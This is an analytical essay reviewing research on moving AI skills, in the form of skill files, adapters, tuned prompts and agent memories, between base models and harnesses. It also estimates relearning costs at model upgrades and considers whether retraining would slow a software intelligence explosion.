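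A skill file is a folder containing a document named SKILL.md, which has a name, a short description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, templates or reference material. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how harnesses load these folders in stages. When a session starts, the harness shows the model only the names and descriptions. If the model decides that a skill applies, the harness loads its instructions, and the model opens the scripts and references as it needs them. An agent can therefore have far more skill files installed than it could read at once.

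Anthropic introduced the skill file format in October 2025, and it became an open standard. Every major harness supported it by November 2026, according to Dong and colleagues. Other vendors could adopt it easily, since a harness only has to scan some folders and show the model a list. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, compared with 37,000 in January 2026, but removed duplicates only within each source. The median instruction document is 4.8 KB long, or about 1,200 tokens.

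### The same file on many models

SkillsBench has 87 tasks, such as detecting network intrusions and analysing laboratory data, and checks each result automatically. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, with and without skill files that people had written for a class of problems rather than a particular model. With the files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. No adapter in the transfer experiments worked unchanged on so many unrelated models.

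Gains in everyday use are probably smaller than this average. When building the benchmark, the team rejected tasks on which the skill files made no measurable difference. They also supplied the right files for each task, whereas a working agent has to pick them out of a large library. Dong and colleagues designed SkillBuffBench to measure that difference but have not yet published results. The study that reported the average gain also had no control using irrelevant text of the same length.

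Even with these advantages, the files lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed an elaborate procedure the task didn't need, and others replaced a better method the model would have used by default. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that a separate benchmark on software repositories also found limited gains, and some losses where a skill file conflicted with the project's own conventions.

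How much skill files help also depends on the harness. Without them, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 43.0% of the tasks in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands, another harness. With the same files, it passed 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

### Files written for one model and used by another

Models can also write skill files. When Li and colleagues had agents write their own before attempting each task, pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no file. Files written from records of agents' past attempts do better. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had five models write such files and tested them on six models in five kinds of work. The files improved results in 75% of the combinations and worsened them in 25%.

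Such a file may contain advice that suits only the model whose attempts it came from. *SkillRevise* (2026) compared skill files made by GPT-5.5 with files revised separately for each of four other models, using 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved. The last column below applies the recovered-lift formula, with each model's own file in place of a newly trained adapter.

| Model | Solved with no file | With GPT-5.5's file | With its own file | Recovered lift |
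|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 | 54% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 | 25% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 | 18% |

The borrowed file helped every model, but two of them gained at most a quarter as much from it as from their own file. *SkillRevise* attributes the differences to how well each model follows GPT-5.5's way of using tools and checking results. The test also included only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, which favours its files, so the shares might be lower on other tasks.

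Huang and colleagues found that it matters which model's experience a skill is drawn from. A spreadsheet skill drawn from GPT-5.4's attempts improved all six models, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while one drawn from the attempts of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the six, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points. But a weak model's experience can still help a stronger one. In *WikiSkill* (2026), files that Qwen-3.5-4B developed for questions about office documents raised the accuracy of Qwen-3.6-27B from 42.1% to 52.9%, even though they lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's own accuracy from 30.2% to 28.5%. The larger model could evidently follow procedures that the smaller one had written down but couldn't carry out.

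Combining several models' experience may filter out such quirks. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills built from several models' attempts, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% with skills built from one model's attempts. Code may carry over better than prose, because a program runs the same way whichever model runs it. In *SkillCraft* (2026), four models each turned their solutions to eight hard tasks into reusable code. Claude's code succeeded every time, whichever of the four models used it, though eight tasks is a small test.

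### Prompts tuned on one model

Prompt optimisation automatically searches for the wording that gives a model its best score. Like fine-tuning, it uses labelled examples, but it produces text. The search can settle on phrases that work only because of how one model responds to them.

Moving these prompts to another model has had mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers raised accuracy on chess puzzles, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested all pairings of 11 models on judging whether one statement follows from another, and a prompt tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), models gained an average of 3.5 points on four programming tasks from their own prompts and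 1.3 from another model's.

A tuned prompt is therefore more like an adapter than a handwritten skill file is. Its owner should keep the labelled examples and expect to tune it again after a model upgrade.

### Memories passed to a new model

An agent that works for one user over months also accumulates facts, such as decisions and deadlines. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested what happens when another model has to use them. Goyal and Ray wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and used random codes as answers, so that no model could know them from pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each turned the histories into free-form notes and into records with fixed fields, such as project, deadline and date. Each model then answered the questions from its own notes and records and from the other model's. The table shows the percentage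 of correct answers.

| Memory format | Model answering | From its own store | From the other model's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6 | 47.5 |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2 | 33.9 |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6 | 84.5 |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Llama did better when it inherited Qwen's notes, and Qwen did worse when it inherited Llama's, because Qwen's notes kept more of the relevant facts. Most of the errors with notes came from facts that the first model had left out, and rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help. The fixed records carried over almost perfectly, but Goyal and Ray designed the fields to fit their questions, which is harder to do for a real user's life.

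The original histories were again useful for repairing inherited notes. Repairs based on the notes alone never brought accuracy to 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the full history, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama never did, because it hit its output limit before finishing.

Some memory systems store a list of numbers alongside the text of each passage, computed by a separate embedding model. They find relevant passages by comparing these lists with the one for the question. A new embedding model uses different coordinates. Goyal and Ray upgraded one and recomputed all the stored numbers, which raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.5%. When they recomputed only half, accuracy reached 47.5%. The system gave no error because the old and new lists had the same length.

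### What text costs and what it leaves out

The model has to read a skill file every time it uses one, while an adapter adds nothing to the prompt. An extra 1,200 tokens hardly matter for an agent that works for an hour, but they would make each request 13 times longer for a film tagger that reads 100-token descriptions. Many providers do charge less for repeated text. A good skill file can also reduce the total number of tokens used. On one diagnostic task in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Claude used 62% fewer tokens with skills refined from experience than with handwritten ones, and another agent, Hermes, used 16% fewer.

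Longer skill files don't reliably work better. In SkillsBench, tasks with compact or standard-length files gained about 20 points, while those with comprehensive documentation gained 0.7 points. The groups contain different tasks, so length may not be the only cause. A company with thousands of product codes can keep them in a searchable file, but the agent must then find the right entry each time. Internalizer turns documents into adapters, which avoids the repeated reading but again ties the result to one base model.

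Text is less reliable than a trained adapter in one respect. The adapter is always active, but with text the model has to notice that a file applies and then follow it. If it did each of these 90% of the time, it would use the skill properly in 81% of cases. But people can read a file and correct a mistake in it, which they can't do with a table of weights. Reading is a poor test of quality, though. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two skill files would work better, it chose correctly 46.4% of the time, and only 15.8% of the time when the gap in performance was at least five points. The files that named specific failures and their remedies tended to work best, even when others read more smoothly.

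Some skills are hard to put into words. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts, the lists of numbers placed before a user's input, to help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in images. The researchers then moved each soft prompt to Qwen3.5-9B, both as raw numbers and as a written description of what the prompt had learned. The numbers did better than the descriptions on 18 of 20 sets of images, by an average of 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The numbers beat the new model without a learned prompt by only 0.8 points on average, so the written descriptions must have made it about 1.5 points worse. Recognising a type of defect in a photograph, or one person's taste in headlines, may be easier to show through examples than to describe.

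### Training a model on what its harness taught it

A skill can start as text and code and later move into weights. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, using two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to plan trips with flights, hotels and sights. A program scored each plan from 0 to 1.

The team first improved the harness without changing the weights. Another model, Kimi K3, read records of failed runs and proposed changes to the prompts, tools and rules, and the team kept the changes that passed a test on 48 tasks. They then trained a LoRA adapter for each model on the best runs under the improved harness, 82 for the smaller model and 98 for the larger. The table shows scores on 72 tasks not used in either step.

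| Model and weights | Original harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, base | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with adapter | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 0.323 | 0.442 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with adapter | 0.454 | 0.449 |

Under the original harness, the adapters added 0.126 and 0.131, about as much as the improved harness had. Tian and colleagues treat differences below 0.035 as noise, and both gains are well above that. As a control, they trained an adapter for the larger model on the same runs with the model's outputs shuffled. That adapter scored 0.227 below the base model, so the gain came from the content of the runs.

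The adapters and the harness had different effects. The smaller model had often got stuck in loops and delivered a plan in only 55% of runs. The improved harness raised that to 90% and the adapter alone raised it to 78%, so the adapter learned part of the behaviour that the harness had produced. The larger model already delivered a plan in nearly all runs. Its adapter cut the share of runs that ended in a poor plan without any procedural fault from 28% to 5%. Changing the harness had not reduced these failures.

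A second test, on navigating websites, gave a different result. The improved harness raised the larger model's score from 0.256 to 0.344, largely because it kept the two most recent pages in view instead of one. Adapters trained on the successful runs didn't improve the score under either harness. An adapter can change how a model uses a page, but it can't supply a page that the harness doesn't show. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend training gains into the model when they come from its behavior, and keeping them in the harness when they depend on the information it provides.

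The harness is the better thing to keep for someone who expects to replace the base model. It consists of text and code, so the owner can run a new model in it, collect new successful runs and train a new adapter on those, which would be data replay with fresh data. But the team developed a separate harness for each of the two Qwen models, so these results don't show how much one model's harness would help its successor.

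### Behaviour tied to one harness

An adapter can depend on the harness as well as on the base model. In *Harness Policy Distillation*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to work in Pi, a harness with its own rules about which actions are allowed and when a task may end. Before this training, the model completed 3.1% of 583 test tasks.

Ordinary fine-tuning on recorded correct actions made the model follow the harness's rules more often but lowered task completion to 2.1%. The recordings show what to do next but not what work remains, so once the model departs from a recording, it can repeat finished work or stop too early.

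Zhu and colleagues replay each recording through the real harness and, before every action, write a short document listing what is complete, what is pending and whether the model may finish. The base model reads this document and proposes actions, and the method keeps one that passes the harness's checks. They then train the model to choose that action both with and without the document, and to write the document itself. In use, the model gets only the normal input. It completed 23.0% of the tasks. On 92 tasks from a different benchmark, also run in Pi, it completed 21.7%, compared with 13.0% before training.

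The procedure for making adapters carried over to three other base models in Pi and to Qwen3-8B in three other harnesses. With rebuilt training data and a new adapter, each combination improved by 9 to 20 percentage points. The experiments don't show how an adapter would perform in a harness it wasn't trained for. If it performed badly, replacing the harness could break a fine-tune even if the base model stayed the same. A company with three base models and four harnesses might then need up to 12 adapters, whereas one skill file would load in every combination.

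### Whether text can replace fine-tuning

Text could replace most fine-tuning if fine-tuning often only brings out an ability the model already has, as in the experiments by Gröger and colleagues. In those cases, a clear instruction may do the same, and better models should need less prompting. Skill files already help models from many companies, and they can still be used after a provider retires a model. In SkillsBench, MiniMax M2.7 with skill files passed 34.9% of the tasks, slightly more than the 32.7% that GLM 5.1, a stronger model, passed without them.

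SkillsBench doesn't compare its files with fine-tunes for the same tasks, so it can't show that text would have been enough. The models failed about half the time even with files chosen for them. The travel-planning adapters fixed a failure that better prompts and tools hadn't, and Qwen3-8B needed training to work in Pi at all.

The evidence that training is necessary comes mostly from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. These follow complicated instructions less reliably than the largest models do, so the need for training may shrink as models improve. Training will probably remain necessary longest for high-volume tasks, where rereading instructions is expensive, and for skills that people can demonstrate but can't explain.

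## What relearning costs do to the speed at which skills spread

Each person has to learn a trade individually, but several writers on AI expect copies of a model to learn collectively, so that a skill one copy learns soon spreads to all of them. However, a weight update works fully only on the base model it was trained on, so every change of base model interrupts this sharing. How much the interruption matters depends on how many skills have to be carried over to the new model and how long each one takes.

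### The case for collective learning

The technical argument comes from the abstract of a talk by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts digital computers with analog ones that exploit the physical quirks of their own hardware. What such an analog machine learns works only on that machine and is lost when it stops working. A newer machine can learn from it only by mimicking its outputs, which Hinton called slow and painful. Digital hardware can run many copies of exactly the same model, so thousands of copies can each train on a different dataset and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes.

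Suppose M copies start from the same weights θ, and copy i works out the change τ_i from its own data. After pooling, every copy has the weights

θ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_M) / M

If M copies of a model each compute a gradient on a different dataset of equal size, the average of those gradients is exactly the gradient on all the data together. After one small step of plain gradient training with that average, each copy is where a single model would be if it had trained on everything. Hinton told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. A trillion bits is 125 GB, which takes 100 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit connection.

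Averaging works less well if the copies spend a month on different jobs. When only one copy in 1,000 has learned a skill, the average contains a thousandth of that copy's change, which is probably too weak to have any effect. Adding the changes at full strength avoids this dilution, but the changes can interfere with each other. The copies would therefore have to exchange small changes often or keep each skill in its own adapter.

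The philosopher Nick Bostrom put more weight on copying than on averaging. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, summarises his argument that digital minds would have better hardware and software than brains. One advantage is that a new copy starts with everything its predecessor knew, whereas a human apprentice starts close to the beginning.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies these ideas to ordinary jobs. He imagines AI systems throughout the economy that each learn on the job and can "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". One AI would in effect learn every job in the world. Patel calls this a broadly deployed intelligence explosion and thinks it could happen without further progress in algorithms.

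His argument assumes continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after deployment, which he said current models lacked. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person. There was no consensus on the timing. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the gap was serious, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more hopeful.

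Even with continual learning, more copies may not mean proportionally more skills. A post on Dwarkesh Podcast predicts that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work and the next 1,000 would learn less. It suggests that total learning might follow a power law in the number of copies. For example, if the number of distinct lessons grew with the square root of the number of copies, 100 times as many copies would learn only ten times as many lessons.

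### Where identical weights are necessary

Hinton's "exactly the same model" is a strict condition, which two models with the same design don't meet if they were trained separately. When Li and Shen blended two such models directly, the result was close to useless. Copies that have drifted slightly apart from a common starting point can still combine their changes approximately, for the same reason that an old adapter often still works after its base model is refreshed.

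Other ways of pooling have looser conditions. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a central AI that sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn. Besides averaging, the copies could send written summaries, share their internal activations, or have their insights edited straight into the central model's weights. (The essay gives this picture a 25% chance of being roughly right.) Written summaries would work between unlike models, but activations and weight edits depend on one model's internal coordinates.

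Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reports the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents could learn on the job, and a "hive mind model" could then learn from all of them in batches through distillation. The agents could have different weights, since distillation needs only their outputs. But each batch takes a training run, so pooling skills this way is slower than swapping weight changes.

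In the skill-file experiments, text was the easiest way to transfer skills between different models, but Patel doubts that it can convey everything. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by writing down each student's mistakes and handing the notes to the next student, who must play from them alone.

### Broadcast and transfer

Within a model generation, the owner of a skill can train one adapter, test it once and send the file to every copy of the model, because the copies are identical. To move the skill to a new generation, the owner has to convert the adapter, distil the old model or retrain on stored data, and then test the result. The new adapter can then go out to every copy of the new model.

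The compute needed to transfer skills to a new model depends on the number of skills and hardly at all on the number of copies. *ReLoRA* assumes that retraining takes 4 GPU-hours for a moderately sized dataset. If a million copies use the skill, that comes to 0.014 seconds of GPU time per copy. Upgrades therefore barely weaken the economic case for collective learning when many copies share the same skills.

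Personal skills don't benefit from this. If each of a million people has an adapter for their own taste in film tags, upgrading to a new model takes a million separate transfers. At 4 GPU-hours each, that would be 4 million GPU-hours, although small adapters take far less.

When a new generation of models arrives and an old fine-tuned model can pass on its skill only through its outputs, it is much like Hinton's analog machines. Unlike those machines, though, it doesn't wear out, so its owner can restart it years later if the files still exist, and many copies can answer prompts at once.

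### How many skills have to move

A simple model shows how the work builds up. Suppose an AI developer or a large company adds a new skills each month and a new base model arrives every G months. At each release, a share f of the skills that the previous base lacked is present in the new one, because general training now covers them. Let P be the number of skills that are still missing and have to move. Then

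P_new = (1 − f) · (P_old + aG)

The bracket contains the skills left over from the previous upgrade and the aG skills learned since then. P stops changing when P_new equals P_old, which happens at

P = aG(1 − f) / f

The inputs below are illustrative. They assume 100 new skills a month, four months between base models and 4 GPU-hours of retraining per skill.

| | f = 0.5 | f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
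| Skills to move at the first upgrade | 200 | 320 |
| At the second | 300 | 576 |
| At the fourth | 375 | 945 |
| Settled level | 400 | 1,600 |
| GPU-hours per upgrade at the settled level | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Time on one chip | 67 days | 267 days |
| Time on 100 chips | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| Time with one chip per skill | 4 hours | 4 hours |

Retraining in parallel takes less time but uses the same number of GPU-hours. With f = 0.2, retraining on a single chip takes 267 days, which is more than twice as long as a generation, so an owner with one chip would never catch up. With 1,600 chips it takes 4 hours but still uses 6,400 GPU-hours. More chips can't reduce the time below the length of one training run unless they also speed up the run itself.

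The share f matters more than any other input. On average, an owner moves each skill (1 − f)/f times over its life, which is once at f = 0.5 and four times at f = 0.2. At f = 0 the formula has no settled level, and the backlog grows by 400 skills at every upgrade. (Skills that the owner no longer wants don't have to move either, so they can count towards f.)

Nobody seems to have measured f directly, but results from earlier sections allow rough estimates. In the tests by Ramp Labs, the larger Qwen3-8B with no adapter achieved about 29% of the gain that training adapters gave Qwen3-4B. Treating that as f gives a settled backlog of about 980 skills and 3,900 GPU-hours. It is a crude proxy, because it compares two model sizes from the same generation and measures average accuracy, not whole skills. For the company that reads scanned documents, f was zero by the same measure, since Gemini 2.5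 Flash without fine-tuning did no better than Gemini 2.0 Flash had.

GPU time may also be the smallest part of the cost. Ramp Labs calculates the cost of maintaining a set of fine-tunes by multiplying the cost per adaptation by the number of tasks and the number of model releases the owner follows. It quotes an estimate of $1,000 to $3,000 for a LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas four GPU-hours at an assumed $3 an hour cost $12. The difference presumably covers larger training runs and related work such as preparing data, trying settings and checking results. At $2,000 per skill, moving 400 skills would cost $800,000 per upgrade, and moving 1,600 would cost $3.2 million.

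Upgrading affects the speed at which skills spread because the new model takes time D to acquire the old skills. If a model generation lasts G, an owner who switches immediately goes without the missing skills for a share D/G of the time. In a four-month generation, that share is about 6% for a one-week delay and half for a two-month delay. An owner who keeps the old model running until the new one is ready loses no skills, but gets the better base model D months late.

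### Whether retraining would block an intelligence explosion

Base models also take time to train, and Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has estimated how much this would slow a software intelligence explosion. In this hypothetical scenario, AI systems can do all AI research, so better software would make them better researchers, who would improve the software faster still. One objection is that the best models take about three months to train, so each improvement might have to wait for the next training run.

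*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress without stopping it. The argument uses an estimate of how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. The central estimate is about 5, but it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

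Retraining adds a step to each cycle of progress, so to double the overall pace, developers have to halve both research time and training time. They can halve training time by using one doubling of software efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency, instead of the five needed without retraining.

In the growth model behind this estimate, the time until progress becomes infinitely fast is approximately

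T = T₀ · N / ln 2

where T₀ is the time software currently takes to double. (Real progress would reach some other limit first.) Raising N from 5 to 6 lengthens T by 20%. If N were 1, a very fast explosion, retraining would raise it to 2 and the time would double. So retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most.

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model, which gave much longer delays. It starts when developers finish a 100-day training run for an AI that can do all AI research, and it assumes that software efficiency then doubles roughly once a month, about ten times faster than in early 2025. These are the months until progress becomes infinitely fast in the model.

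| N | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 100 days | Retraining, first run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the time if training runs start out long and doubles it if they start out short. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up, whereas the spreadsheet assumes that automation arrives suddenly, while long runs are still the norm.

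The spreadsheet keeps one model and trains it continuously with half of the available compute, while the other half goes into finding better algorithms. Despite its title, it doesn't model retraining from scratch. After 100 days, the model has had the equivalent of 2.5 times its original training, and after 200 days, 13 times. (Forethought's text gives 100 times for day 200, which doesn't match its own figures.) Ege Erdil, an economist who studies AI, made a version in which each new model is trained from scratch, but the note gives no results from it.

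Training a new model from scratch would probably take longer than continuing to train the existing one. The original run used all the compute for 100 days, so a new run on half the compute would need 200 days to match the existing model, or 50 days if algorithms had become four times as efficient. The continuously trained model improves from the first day, provided that the new algorithms work with its existing weights. Some don't, because they change the architecture.

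Critics of such forecasts have concentrated on the underlying growth estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that earlier work used flawed data and a flawed model. In the usual model, doubling the research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ, where r stands for the returns to research. If AI systems do all the research and their output grows in step with software efficiency, then

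N = r / (r − 1)

An N of 5 corresponds to r = 1.25, and an N of 6 to r = 1.2. An error of 0.05 in r is therefore as large as the effect of retraining in Forethought's first estimate. If r is 1.1, N is 11, and if r is 1 or less, progress doesn't accelerate at all, with or without retraining. A reader commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later forecast of the same kind, worried that its formal presentation would make crude estimates look like real evidence. The criticism also applies to the retraining note, though Forethought is open about how rough it is.

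In its model without retraining, Forethought treats some improvements as instant, such as better prompts, better use of tools and perhaps fine-tuning. These are nearly instant within a model generation, but fine-tunes and tuned prompts usually need redoing for the next base model. Forethought argues that every step in the cycle has to get shorter for the whole cycle to speed up. Moving old skills to the new model is one of those steps. More efficient training would probably shorten the adapter runs as well as the base model's run, but it wouldn't shorten a month of testing by customers.

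### Why the delay may be short

Most skills can move to a new model independently of each other, so an owner with enough chips can retrain all of them at once. A developer that makes its own base models can also start early, because it has the new base weeks or months before its customers do and can retrain the adapters during safety testing. Customers might then not notice any delay.

The large AI companies already routinely reteach many skills to new models. Dwarkesh Podcast describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, which teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Building an environment is the expensive part, and the developer can then use it in the normal training of each new model.

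Stronger base models already have more of the old skills, which raises f, and they may need fewer examples to learn the rest. The second effect is uncertain: PorTAL needed less data because it reused components, not because its base model was stronger.

AI systems could also do the migration. Collecting the stored examples, starting a training run, comparing the results with the old model and trying other settings is mostly routine software work. Migration is harder when the skill has no stored test. Patel wrote that having a model invent its own practice problems from a person's general feedback "just sounds really hard". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a reply published with the essay on Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He thought that an automated training loop run by the AI would probably work for Patel's own examples, such as choosing clips from a podcast, but that nobody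 had yet turned it into an easy-to-use feature.

### Why the delay may be long

Missing data is the hardest problem, because more computing power can't make up for it. If the owner has lost both the examples and the old model, the new model has to relearn the skill from fresh experience, only as fast as that experience arrives. For example, to replace a model that learned to handle a firm's year-end accounts from three annual closings, the new model would need three more years, unless someone could simulate the closings.

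In a separate article, Forethought considered the related objection that AI systems would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought doubts that this would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. That may be right for AI progress as a whole, but a company that has deleted its records could still face a long delay while it collects new ones.

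Some training is slow because each step depends on the one before. Patel points out that in long computer tasks, an AI may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Suppose a skill takes 500 rounds of two-hour attempts, and the model has to learn from each round before starting the next. Those 500 rounds take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, on any number of chips. More chips allow more attempts per round, which might reduce the number of rounds, but they can't shorten an attempt. By the earlier formula, six weeks is more than a third of a four-month generation.

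Learning on the job may also take far more compute than training a small adapter. Greenblatt argued that if learning efficiently from little experience takes a lot of compute, the AI in Patel's scenario might not become superintelligent very quickly. The same limit would apply to relearning. At 400 GPU-hours per skill instead of 4, the settled backlog in the table would take 160,000 or 640,000 GPU-hours per upgrade.

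Testing may take the longest, because a careful owner has to check individual answers as well as the average score. If each skill takes an hour to check, one person needs ten working weeks to check 400 skills. A team can divide the work, but some checks need real customers and a fixed period of time. A bank that wants to see a month of transactions before it trusts a new model has to wait a month, however fast the training was.

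Separate adapters can at least be tested separately. If the owner merges 400 skills into one model so that any copy can use them all at once, each skill may interfere with the others. Nobody would test all 79,800 possible pairs, so the owner would have to test a sample and watch for errors after release.

These delays matter most if progress speeds up. A fixed two-week testing period takes up about an eighth of a four-month generation, but nearly half of a one-month generation. With generations that short, an owner would probably start skipping releases.

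### The incentive to keep one lineage

A lineage is a series of models in which each version continues training from the weights of the last. Developers can avoid most of the work of transferring skills by staying within one lineage, because old adapters often still work on the updated model.

One of the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expects continual learning to start with developers adding another fine-tuning run to the same model every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from work on real jobs. In a reply on Dwarkesh Podcast, the forecaster called this a "janky unprincipled solution" that would give way to something more elegant. Skills would not need to be transferred as long as developers kept updating the same model, though each added run could damage skills from earlier ones.

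The upgrade model gives some idea of how strong the incentive to delay upgrading is. Suppose f is again 0.5, a new base model appears every four months, and an owner starts with no skills and adds 100 a month for two years. An owner who moves to all six releases makes about 2,000 transfers (200 + 300 + 350 + 375 + 388 + 394). An owner who moves only to the sixth makes 394, because they avoid moving the same skills repeatedly. Waiting saves about 80% of the transfers, but the owner spends two years on an older base.

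Waiting is less attractive for skills that general training never provides, such as a company's product codes or the habits of one office. With f = 0, an owner who waits two years has 2,400 skills to move at once, and one who waits four years has 4,800. Moving at every release would still require more relearning in total, but the single large move becomes more daunting each year, so the owner may put off adopting a better base model for a long time.

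On-the-job learning produces mostly this kind of skill. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, people underrate how much of most jobs consists of knowledge specific to one company and its circumstances. If so, the collective learning that Patel expects would build up the skills that tie a developer to its existing line of models. Stacking fine-tuning runs on the same model makes this worse, since it leaves no separate files to convert. A new base model would have to relearn years of accumulated skills before customers would prefer it.

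Staying within one model lineage also has drawbacks. Some of the best improvements may require a new tokenizer or type of attention, which would break old adapters. Apple and Alibaba both accepted that tradeoff in 2026. Hidden traits, like the liking for owls, can also persist from one version to the next.

Competitors put pressure on a developer that keeps an old architecture too long. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, the first company to make progress on continual learning is unlikely to gain a runaway advantage, because rivals would soon work out how the feature operates and copy it. They wouldn't get the skills that the leader's models had already learned at work, so an established lineage could keep some advantage. But a rival with no old skills to protect can adopt a better architecture immediately, and customers can bring it any examples and written instructions of their own that they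 have kept.

How hard it is to move to a new base model depends on what the developer has kept. A developer with the tasks, graders and verified answers behind each update can retrain the new model on all of them before release. With only the latest weights, it can distil only the skills it remembers to prompt the old model for.
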